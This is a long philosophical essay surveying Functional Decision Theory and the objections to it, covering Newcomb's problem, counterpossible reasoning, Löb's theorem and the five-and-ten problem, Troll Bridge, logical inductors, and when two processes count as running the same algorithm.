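Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, change how an agent weighs outcomes instead of what she imagines. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition H about the past, which she is 99% sure is true. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and costs her $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws of nature together entail that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90 and recommends it, although she can win only if something breaks those laws.

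Their remedy, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps. Simone first sets aside any combination of an act and a state of the world that she is certain would violate the laws. Then, for each act, she rescales her probabilities over the remaining states. Finally, she calculates expected utility as CDT does. The first step rules out betting when H is true, so the only remaining case in which she bets is one where she loses $10. Refusing is worth $0, so she refuses. Following the same procedure in Ahmed's bet on the past, she leaves her arm down.

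Sandgren and Williamson want their theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it does when the predictor might be wrong without any violation of the laws. But if an agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, the theory excludes the cases where she takes both boxes and box B is full, or takes one box and it is empty. She then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that the theory always recommends taking both boxes.

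Kment goes further and combines CDT with EDT. He thinks an agent should hold fixed the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluate each option assuming it is compatible with them. So she should use EDT on the supposition that those facts determine her act, and CDT on the supposition that they don't. She then averages the two valuations, weighting each by how probable she thinks its supposition is.

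This can make a large difference in Newcomb's problem. Let w be the weight she gives to the supposition that such facts determine her act, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice she makes. EDT favours taking one box by $979,000, and CDT favours taking both by $1,000. Taking one box is then better if w × $979,000 is more than (1 − w) × $1,000, which holds when w is above about 0.1%. So an agent who gives even a little weight to determinism could take one box without holding any view about algorithms or their outputs.

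### Does the function fix the act, or the act the function?

FDT's graphs have an arrow from the decision function to the act, as if the function came first and the agent's body carried it out. One can object that this gets the order of explanation backwards. A brain obeys physical laws, and the function it computes is just a summary of what it would do with various inputs. On this view, the brain determines which function describes it, and the function has no influence on what the brain does.

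The objection is weaker for some computer programs. If a programmer writes a program to print squares, and corrects it whenever it prints anything else, facts about squaring help to explain what it prints. But evolution and experience produced the human brain bit by bit. Nobody built it to match a chosen mathematical function, and any function it computes is something people describe afterwards.

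Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead say that decision-makers who reason alike depend on each other. This removes the suspicious arrow but makes the relation symmetrical. If Fiona's twin depends on her, she depends equally on her twin, and it is no longer clear why either should think of herself as the one in control. Carlsmith notices the same symmetry between his two AI systems. He calls the copy a puppet, adds that the original is equally the copy's puppet, and concludes that neither is a puppet and both are free.

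In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov recommends thinking of the agent as the algorithm that all its instances carry out, rather than as one instance that controls the others, partly because the agent's policy can also affect which instances exist. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares also attributes Carlsmith's sense of magic to a faulty framing. If the agent is the algorithm, its acting in two places is not mysterious. But the objection about order still applies in another form, because a person can't identify herself with her algorithm unless something determines which algorithm that is.

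### Influence without logical outputs

Some philosophers have argued for a similar kind of influence without mentioning functions. A reader's comment on *On Functional Decision Theory* cites John Leslie's 1991 *Mind* article, "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw". Leslie argues that someone who kills a bird with a stone thereby ensures that their perfect clone kills one too. He calls this "quasi-causation" and applies it to Newcomb's problem.

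"Ensuring" is a useful word here because it suggests more than evidence without implying physical influence, but its use needs some limit. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, smoking would be a perfectly reliable sign of the lesion, but a smoker wouldn't ensure that she had it. Distinguishing the clone case from the lesion case requires some account of why the two events go together, and functional decision theorists introduced subjunctive dependence to provide one.

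Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box for causal reasons. An ordinary decision model represents an agent's options and what they cause. Spohn adds a reflexive model, which also represents how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act. In Newcomb's problem, the state of mind that leads her to take one box can then also cause the prediction. Spohn treats the toxin puzzle the same way. A rich man will pay someone a fortune tonight if she now intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow, and she will keep the money whether or not she drinks it. Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist can rationally drink it.

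This keeps all the influence causal, but the timing is awkward because the state of mind that caused the prediction existed before the predictor filled the boxes. If the agent is still undecided when she faces the boxes, a causal decision theorist will say that any intention she forms then comes too late to affect the prediction. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a response to Spohn, also concludes that the agent should take one box, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

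Carlsmith's argument relies on a strong correlation between the two systems' choices, which he thinks an agent should take into account as far as it holds. The argument doesn't require intentions that cause predictions or a shared function, and he expects it to work even if the copying introduces small errors, or one system wears a blue hat and the other a red one. This makes his position easier to defend than Fiona's, but it also brings him close to EDT, which he believes has problems of its own. Fiona ignores correlations like the one between smoking and cancer, and to justify this she has to say what would have been different if her function had returned something else.

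## Supposing that the algorithm returns something else

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona's function returns "one box". To check that this is the best output, she has to compare it with "both boxes", so she supposes that the same function returns "both boxes" for the same beliefs, goals and observations. This is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and Fiona uses one to choose: "If my function returned 'both boxes', box B would probably be empty."

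The standard account of what-if statements, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, doesn't help Fiona. On this account, "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most like ours in which she strikes it. When the "if" clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true by default, much as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true when the room contains no unicorns. So it is true that box B would be empty if her function returned "both boxes", and also true that it would be full. She can't compare her options when every such statement about one of them is true.

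Mathematical practice leads to the same trouble. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers the proof that there is no largest prime. A mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of those primes, so there must be a larger prime, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd, so they are happy to say that if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger one.

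Logicians call the rule that everything follows from a contradiction the principle of explosion. Suppose that a statement P is both true and false. Since P is true, "P or the moon is made of cheese" is true. Since P is also false, the moon must be made of cheese. Schwarz concludes that FDT is "doomed" if Fiona's suppositions work this way, because supposing that her function returns "both boxes" would then imply that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

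In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that in the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical statement is true. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world without atoms or electrons and with nothing of value in it. Fiona plainly shouldn't have that world in mind when she considers taking a second box. Until somebody explains what she should have in mind, he regards FDT as a "promissory note" rather than a decision theory.

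### Which other facts stay put

Some philosophers reject the standard account of counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several discussions of the subject, including Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno's 2007 paper "Why Counterpossibles Are Non-Trivial". If some counterpossibles are false, Fiona's comparison could make sense, but she would still need to know which ones are true.

The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* grants that logicians can model impossible suppositions and locates the difficulty here. It lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

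- Nothing else about arithmetic changes. Subtracting the same numbers from both sides then gives the result that 0 is not equal to 0.
- Addition works normally except for this one pair of numbers. But 6288 + 1 + 1047 is still 7336, so it now matters how one groups the numbers.
- The plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" refers to some other number.
- People write numbers on the right of an equals sign in base 16.

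The last three only change what the symbols mean, so they involve no impossibility. Fiona faces the same choices when she supposes that FDT recommends taking both boxes. She might imagine an exception for this one problem, a different procedure with the same name, or different laws of logic, and the definition of FDT doesn't specify which.

Schwarz raises a practical version of this worry. Suppose FDT returns one act in problem P and another in a different problem, P′, and Fiona imagines it returning something else in P. If this also changes what she imagines it returning in P′, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other. For example, if imagining that she takes both boxes also meant imagining that she pays blackmailers, the cost of the blackmail would count against taking both boxes, even if no blackmailer were involved. Fiona's graph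 avoids this because each output has its own node and she changes only one. But this leaves open what would make the graph correct.

### Incoherent probabilities

Fiona also needs probabilities, since her predictor sometimes makes mistakes. In ordinary probability theory, anyone certain of some premises must be certain of whatever follows from them. While Fiona imagines taking both boxes, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Schwarz remarks that if she were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, she would have no basis for predicting anything. But these elementary mathematical facts entail that her function returns "one box", which she is supposing to be false. The numbers she calculates with are therefore not probabilities in the classical sense.

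This threatens an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions, one can describe her as maximising expected utility. Joyce's theorem covers both EDT and CDT, which value outcomes in the same way but judge acts from different standpoints. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it covers FDT too, because FDT just supplies a third standpoint.

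Schwarz doubts this for two reasons. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something, and Fiona's apparently don't. The theorem also assumes that an agent who supposes an act is certain, within that supposition, that she performs it. Fiona's supposition about refusing blackmail fails this condition, because within it she probably never receives a threat and so never refuses one.

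Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer the first point by comparing Fiona's imagined scenarios to "notes on scratch paper", which are tools for choosing and not beliefs about the world. Incoherent notes might do no harm if they reliably led to good choices. But someone who defends FDT this way can't also rely on a theorem about coherent suppositions.

### How mathematicians reason about falsehoods

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is its lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They nevertheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because people already seem able to do what the theory requires. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona also only has to work out how a prediction of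 her would change if her algorithm had a different output, rather than handle every impossible supposition. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and thinking about what that implies.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who reasons from the falsity of an unsettled conjecture doesn't know whether she is supposing something impossible. Once she has proved the conjecture, she stops treating its falsity as possible. Fiona, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is nearly certain that her function returns "one box", but still has to evaluate the supposition that it returns "both boxes". The mathematician also asks only what follows from her supposition. If Fiona does the same and knows enough about her own function, she faces the same problem as with Schwarz's round square.

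Everyday thinking about predictors doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who thinks "If I were planning to cheat, she would have noticed" is imagining a slightly different but possible version of themselves. People's skill at such reasoning may show that they can do it without counterpossibles.

### An agent that searches for proofs

One way to make the idea precise is to have an agent prove what each of its outputs would lead to. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that has a copy of its own code, a program that describes the world, a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. For each outcome, starting with the best, it checks each policy in turn for a proof of the statement "If I return this policy, the world program returns this outcome." It adopts the first policy for which there is a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms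 for the whole numbers, which is strong enough to describe how programs run.

The "if" in these proofs is the ordinary "if" of formal logic. A statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

Suppose the program faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who runs a copy of its code. The program has nothing to observe, so a policy is just an act.

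1. The program first looks for a way to get $1,001,000. If it returns "one box", it gets a million at most. If it returns "both boxes", the copy does too, and box B is empty. So it finds no proof that either output leads to $1,001,000.
2. It then looks for a way to get $1,000,000. If it returns "one box", the copy also returns "one box", the predictor fills box B, and the program gets a million. All of this follows from the code, so there is a proof.
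3. The program returns "one box".

The program doesn't need a graph, and nobody has to specify that the predictor is running a copy of it, because the proof establishes that. Soares and Fallenstein apply the program to retro blackmail in the same way, and it refuses to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, conclude that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that the program won't return "both boxes", so explosion doesn't undermine step 1. If it could prove this, it could also prove that returning "both boxes" leads to $1,001,000, or to anything else. The program would then act on such a proof and return an output that arithmetic proves it won't return.

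The program loses this protection when it evaluates something other than itself. Suppose an algorithm always returns "Low", and one asks whether "High" (worth 3), "Med" (worth 2) or "Low" (worth 1) would have been best for it. One can prove in arithmetic that the algorithm never returns "Med", and therefore also that if it returns "Med", the outcome is worth 3. The search may therefore select "Med". Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question even makes sense for such an algorithm, and ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

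The program has other limits. It needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end. It also needs proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome, so it is of little use where chance is involved. And it can lose to a less capable opponent. In a game from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and the program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human writes 9 because they have heard that the program is a powerful predictor, and the program predicts this and writes 1.

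### Five and ten

Soares and Fallenstein's program is safe from its own bogus proofs because it looks for the best outcomes first and never misses a proof. A program that searches differently can fail at the much easier problem of choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

Suppose the program searches, up to some generous limit, for a proof that taking the five pays one amount and taking the ten pays a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems sensible, since it takes the five only if it can prove that the five is better.

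Let S be the statement "If the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing." The program's mistake then follows in five steps.

1. Suppose the program can find a proof of S. According to S, the five pays more, so the program takes the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is automatically true as well.
3. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. Arithmetic can prove this, because it follows from the program's code.
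4. Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, applies to any statement S. If arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.
5. So there is a proof of S. The program finds it and takes the five.

The program has made no logical error. The statement "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true, but only because the program never takes the ten.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. This is surprising because one might expect arithmetic to prove this for every S. If S is "0 = 1", arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable only if it can also prove that 0 = 1. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

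*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the program contains a simpler rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", which is obviously bad when stated this way. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* distinguishes this failure from ordinary explosion, which gives a bogus result once the agent has proved that it won't take an action. The agent comes to prove this because it will act on the proof, as Löb's theorem explains.

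Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while this program stops searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) provides a version for reasoners with limited resources, so limiting the search isn't a reliable way to avoid the problem.

The same kind of circularity can also be useful. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch shows that programs with limited resources can also cooperate this way. Any repair that stopped agents from using Löb's theorem altogether would therefore prevent them from cooperating by this method.

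### Doing what one has proved one won't do

The usual fix is the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

With this rule in place, suppose again that there is a proof of S, which implies that taking the ten pays nothing. The program can also prove from the description of the problem that taking the ten pays $10. These two results can both be true only if it doesn't take the ten, so it has a proof that it won't. The chicken rule then makes it take the ten and get $10, so S is false. Arithmetic can therefore no longer prove that if S is provable, then S is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

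If arithmetic is consistent, the program never uses the rule, because it never finds a proof that it won't take some action, which taking the action would refute. But a program with a limited search must look far enough to find such proofs before it starts comparing payoffs. The rule also commits the program to taking any action on its list, however terrible, if it proves that it won't take that action.

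### Agents that bet on mathematics

Proof is a demanding standard, so an agent in a realistic situation will usually have to work with probabilities. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It resembles a market in which traders bet on unsettled statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Dai's 2009 proposal had only a placeholder for how to assign such probabilities.

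Logical inductors don't solve five-and-ten. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses the market's conditional bets to estimate what it would get from each bill, and takes whichever looks better. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the ten is cancelled if the agent takes the five. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the ten would turn out badly. The agent takes the five and the bet is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time, and the agent never finds out that the trader was wrong.

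A commenter replied that no chicken rule is needed with a halting oracle, so this obstacle seems to come from the approximation rather than the ideal. Another explained that a market constrained to agree with what has already been proved would take the ten in this example. The example stands in for harder cases, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience.

One remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random, which settles some of these bets. The agent then learns to take the ten nearly all the time. But random choices can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, and an agent can also learn the wrong action by exploring. Suppose that it gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it can't tell when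 the agent is about to explore. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction is therefore the same whichever bill it takes, and taking the ten adds the small reward. The agent learns to take the ten and loses the large reward, which is in effect what happens to an agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The post's second obstacle concerns updateless choice. An agent may know a mathematical fact that a powerful predictor doesn't, yet do better overall by behaving as the predictor would want if that fact were different. People do something similar when they refuse to say whether they know a secret, even if they don't, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do. Fiona could choose such a policy by going back to the probabilities she had before she learned the fact. But nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed starting beliefs.

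### The troll under the bridge

The post *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take another route for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the reason counts as dumb if arithmetic is inconsistent.

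The agent looks for proofs of what each action would pay and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I cross, and that I can prove that crossing pays −10.
2. I can also prove that not crossing pays 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays more than −10.
3. Arithmetic would then prove two different payoffs for the same action, so it would be inconsistent.
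4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed pay −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, so it stays off the bridge.

Staying off the bridge is understandable for an agent that relies only on proof, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. Its certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed is much harder to defend. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to decide that arithmetic is very probably consistent and take the risk. But the agent may have a chicken rule, which makes it cross whenever it gives crossing a probability of zero. If the troll punishes crossing for that reason, a similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would blow up the bridge. It would then refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by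 only 0.000001.

A logical inductor that sometimes explores may cross safely many times, with the troll punishing only its random crossings, and still stop crossing once it finds the proof. By contrast, an agent that learns purely by trial and error can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats the failure of more pessimistic learners as a less severe problem, because that failure depends on their low initial expectations and on the troll punishing exploration.

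One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane: if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner could do, so it shouldn't cross. The reply drew an analogy with a chess player, who can't tell whether a move would be insane until she has thought through its consequences and shouldn't assume, while doing so, that she has gone mad. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

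The post compares the agent to an evidential decision theorist who won't smoke. The inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, and crossing is a sign of it. On this comparison, an agent that proves what follows from "I cross" is treating its own act as an observation, as EDT does. This matters for FDT because Fiona is supposed to smoke. A proof-based agent may reach her answer in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't distinguish what depends on its output from what its output is only evidence of.

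A chicken rule blocks bogus proofs but makes the agent vulnerable to the troll. According to the post, one response would be to block the proofs in a completely different way, perhaps through a full account of logical counterfactuals. Another would be to accept that the problem is too hard and that agents will sometimes reason this way.

### Imagining a different agent

Fiona might avoid all this by not supposing anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant called FDT′, in which the agent asks, "What if I made my decisions using a different function?" She goes through a set of decision functions, works out how well she would do with each, and imitates the best. Her actual function, which carries out this search, isn't in the set.

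Yudkowsky and Soares reject FDT′ because an agent who follows it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has predicted her actual function, so the prediction stays the same if she imagines only that she is now using a different one. To get the answer they want, which is to take one box, she must also imagine that everyone who predicted her actual function predicted it as if it behaved like the other one. She then needs to know what would happen if her function behaved in a way it can't, which is what FDT′ was meant to avoid.

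Schwarz asks why Fiona couldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A when facing this problem. Some possible agents do choose A, so the supposition isn't impossible. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that Fiona is certain she follows FDT and must hold this fixed in anything she supposes, and Schwarz complains that they give no reason.

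Schwarz's suggestion works well when the predictor has studied the agent. If she had already been the kind of person who takes one box when she was examined, the predictor would have filled box B. The suggestion succeeds where FDT′ fails because the agent imagines having been different all along, not just from the moment of choice. It also gives a more comfortable answer in his Procreation case. If the son had been the kind of man who doesn't have children, his father would still have been the same, so the son can remain childless.

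But Schwarz's supposition doesn't give Yudkowsky and Soares the result they want when the link between two agents is purely mathematical. Suppose Fiona's twin is a stranger on the other side of the universe who came to use the same function independently. If Fiona had been a different kind of agent, the stranger would still have been the same. Fiona would therefore defect, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want her to cooperate because both choices depend on the same function. The resulting theory is closer to Fisher's disposition-based theory.

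*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use explosion instead. If Fiona's function returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" leads to a contradiction, but supposing that it returns "one box" doesn't. So one could discard every option whose imagined world is "contaminated" by a contradiction and keep the rest. The post calls this speculative and points out that failing to prove a world consistent doesn't show that it is contaminated. A more basic problem is that the test can identify what a function returns, but not what it would be best to return. If Fiona's function had been a foolish one that returned "both boxes", the test would have kept "both boxes".

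### Being unsure which agent one is

A more developed alternative replaces the impossible supposition with the agent's uncertainty about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that treats itself as part of the world it predicts. Each of its hypotheses is a program for a whole universe, including the agent. It doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know exactly which policy it is running, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else.

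When this agent considers an action, it gives more weight to the universes in which it would take that action and works out what else is likely to be true in them. Suppose it faces a twin in a prisoner's dilemma and starts with four hypotheses, giving 45% to both cooperating, 45% to both defecting, and 5% to each of the two ways they could differ. If it cooperates, the chance that its twin cooperates is 45 out of 50, or 90%. If it defects, that chance is 10%. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, a 90% chance of matching its twin is enough to make cooperating better, so it cooperates. Every hypothesis it considers is consistent, and it never imagines a function returning something that the function can't return.

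Meulemans and colleagues also explain why such an agent would expect others to resemble it. The agent starts out favouring universes that a short program can describe. A universe in which two agents share most of their workings has a shorter description than one in which they have nothing in common, because the shared part has to be described only once. They prove that, given such starting beliefs, what the agent learns about itself affects what it believes about the rest of the world. They present this as a way to achieve much of what FDT aims for on the "solid foundation of Bayesian inference".

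They also say that their theory is a form of EDT, so it doesn't support FDT's distinctive advice. An agent that conditions on its acts after seeing the evidence should take both transparent boxes and pay the sender of the termite letter, as Eve does. Someone who wants Fiona's answers in those cases needs another way to decide which connections count.

The five-and-ten failure also occurs in this framework. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs from the policy and never learns that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, there are beliefs of this kind that make the policy look best. Exploration can correct such beliefs, but random experiments can also leave the agent unable to act at all, and how to explore safely is an open problem.

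The ideal agent is also impossible to build, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Meulemans and colleagues don't yet know how well an approximation would preserve its advantages. Several such agents can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle, whose answers have been made to fit together in advance.

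## When another process counts as running the same algorithm

Even if Fiona knew what it means to suppose that her function returns a different output, she would still need to know what else would change with it. All of FDT's distinctive advice depends on this. Fiona takes one box because she thinks the prediction depends on her function's output, and she smokes because she thinks the lesion doesn't. She leaves $1,000 behind for nothing if she wrongly thinks a prediction depends on that output, and probably loses a million dollars if she wrongly thinks it doesn't.

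The clearest case is an exact simulation, in which a predictor copies a deterministic program, runs the copy on the same inputs and reads the answer. The copy computes the same function as the original, so FDT recommends taking one box. Other predictors know much less. They might have only a rough model of the agent's reasoning, a psychological profile based on an interview, or her place of birth.

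Yudkowsky and Soares defined subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function. Strictly speaking, a rough model of Fiona computes a different function that usually gives the same answer. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT therefore applies only if the predictor runs an exact simulation. Defenders usually treat a rough model as the same function with occasional errors, as Soares and Fallenstein did with the opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time. But they stipulated that this opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm. An 80% match doesn't establish that dependence, since two people might match that often because they grew up in the same town.

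### A predictor who knows only nationality

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Other predictors might rely on how the agent has acted before, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour so that she struggles to leave it. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their algorithms. If so, FDT would treat most predictions as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

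Demski suggested that FDT's proponents could accept this and take both boxes in such cases. A hypothetical case supports this. Suppose that 90% of Scots take one box, 90% of the English take both, and equal numbers of each play. The predictor fills box B for every Scot and no one else, so it is right 90% of the time.

| Average winnings | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
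| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall, but only because most of them are Scots. Within each nationality, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more.

MacAskill replies that the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is probably true of many one-boxers. But FDT and EDT agree in his example, since people know their own nationality. An evidential theorist who knows that she is Scottish expects the million whatever she chooses, so she takes both boxes too. The two theories recommend different choices only if the agent can't tell which of the predictor's categories she belongs to.

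His example of past behaviour is also less of a problem than the others. If a predictor has watched Fiona play 100 earlier games, her function also produced those choices, so the record would have been different if the function's output had been.

Fiona could try to avoid the question by using probabilities and asking how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box". *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, which would stop her from smoking. Counting only what she would learn about other algorithms doesn't help either. Suppose a lesion makes people want to smoke but does no harm itself, and a separate algorithm checks for the lesion and damages the health of anyone who has it. Fiona's smoking is evidence of what that algorithm returned, but it is as harmless as in the original case.

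### A tiny change that reverses the advice

In his next objection, MacAskill imagines a physical condition, S, that makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. If S puts the money there directly, FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that a person looks for S and fills the box when she finds it. He assumes that FDT's proponents would switch to recommending one box, and asks why the person's involvement should matter.

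They needn't switch, because this person is like the predictor in *Cheating Death in Damascus* who looks only at eye colour, and FDT recommends taking both boxes there. MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. In it, S gradually becomes more complicated over a long series of cases, until it is a full predictor reasoning about the agent. FDT's advice must change somewhere in the series, so a tiny physical difference determines whether she should leave the thousand.

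Any theory that chooses between two acts must switch from one to the other at some point. EDT switches from taking both boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. The two options are equally good at that point, so it hardly matters which side a nearby case falls on. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, however, the relative value of taking one box jumps when the dependence is present. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box goes from $1,000 worse than taking both to $979,000 better.

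Fiona could smooth out the jump by being unsure whether the prediction depends on her function. As in Kment's combination of CDT and EDT, a probability of about 0.1% that it does would be enough to favour taking one box, and the advantage of doing so would grow steadily as she became more confident. This works only if there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her function.

### Two methods that always agree

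*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds an argument based on a principle it calls "equivalent predictions": if two methods of prediction always give the same result, an agent's choice shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used. Suppose a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One predictor tests for the gene, and another runs a simulation that is also right 99.9% of the time and is wrong about exactly the same people. Each predictor puts $3,000 in box B if it expects the person to take only that box, and the other box holds $1,000. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor used the gene test, but only box B if it used the simulation.

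The essay then imagines that both predictors send a signal, and whichever arrives first determines what goes in the box. The order matters to Fiona even though the signals always agree. If s is the probability that the simulation's signal arrives first, she takes one box when s × 0.998 × $3,000 is more than $1,000, which means s is above about 33%.

Fiona can answer that the methods agree about what people actually do, but would disagree if her function had a different output, because the simulation would then have given a different result while her gene would have been the same. This answer is consistent, and she can't easily give another. If she took one box with both predictors, she would be treating a gene as something that depends on her choice, and would have no reason left to smoke. If she took both boxes with both predictors, she would be following CDT. So FDT has to reject the principle.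 Someone who finds the principle obvious therefore has a reason to reject FDT, even if everybody agrees about which processes compute which functions.

The essay also describes what it calls a paradox, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until the game and who then defects. If she defects too, both ran the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they ran different algorithms, so she should have defected. The puzzle disappears if both players are deterministic and receive the same inputs, because whether they run the same function is then already settled. If they do, the other player's defection is no more fixed than the agent's own. The puzzle remains for people who are alike only in ways a psychologist could detect.

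### Two calculators with opposite signs

MacAskill's deepest objection is that nothing about a physical process settles which algorithm it runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Perhaps the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign. Or perhaps a minus sign means "positive" in that country, and the two machines do the same arithmetic in different notations. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and how people interpret the symbols determines which algorithm each one runs. If so, even a simulation runs Fiona's algorithm under one interpretation and a different algorithm under another.

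The meaning of the minus sign may not matter for her purposes, though. She needs to know whether the foreign display would have been different if the ordinary one had been, and the two displays vary together whichever way the sign is read. The choice of an opponent who always does the opposite also varies with hers, even if nobody would call the two algorithms the same.

If any interpretation of a physical process is allowed, too many processes count as running the same algorithm. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if its physical states can be mapped onto the steps of the calculation, so a complicated process computes a great many functions at once. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match Fiona's algorithm in this way. When she considers taking both boxes, she would then have to suppose that the economy is different too,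 and the difference in its value could far exceed the money in the boxes.

Demski replied that other theories also face this indeterminacy, and that FDT at least addresses it. EDT, for instance, has trouble with programs that can prove too much about their own actions. But that is a different problem, and a causal theorist doesn't need to know whether two calculators compute the same function to decide what to do.

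### Correlations that survive a change of source code

In January 2020 a defender of FDT offered a test that doesn't require identical algorithms. In this test, a designer chooses an agent's source code before releasing the agent into a world with predictors. A prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that the designer's choice of code can't break. If a predictor looks only at eye colour, the designer can break the correlation by writing code that makes the agent take both boxes, because the prediction will stay the same. If the predictor studies the code, or the agent's behaviour in earlier games, the prediction will change with the code.

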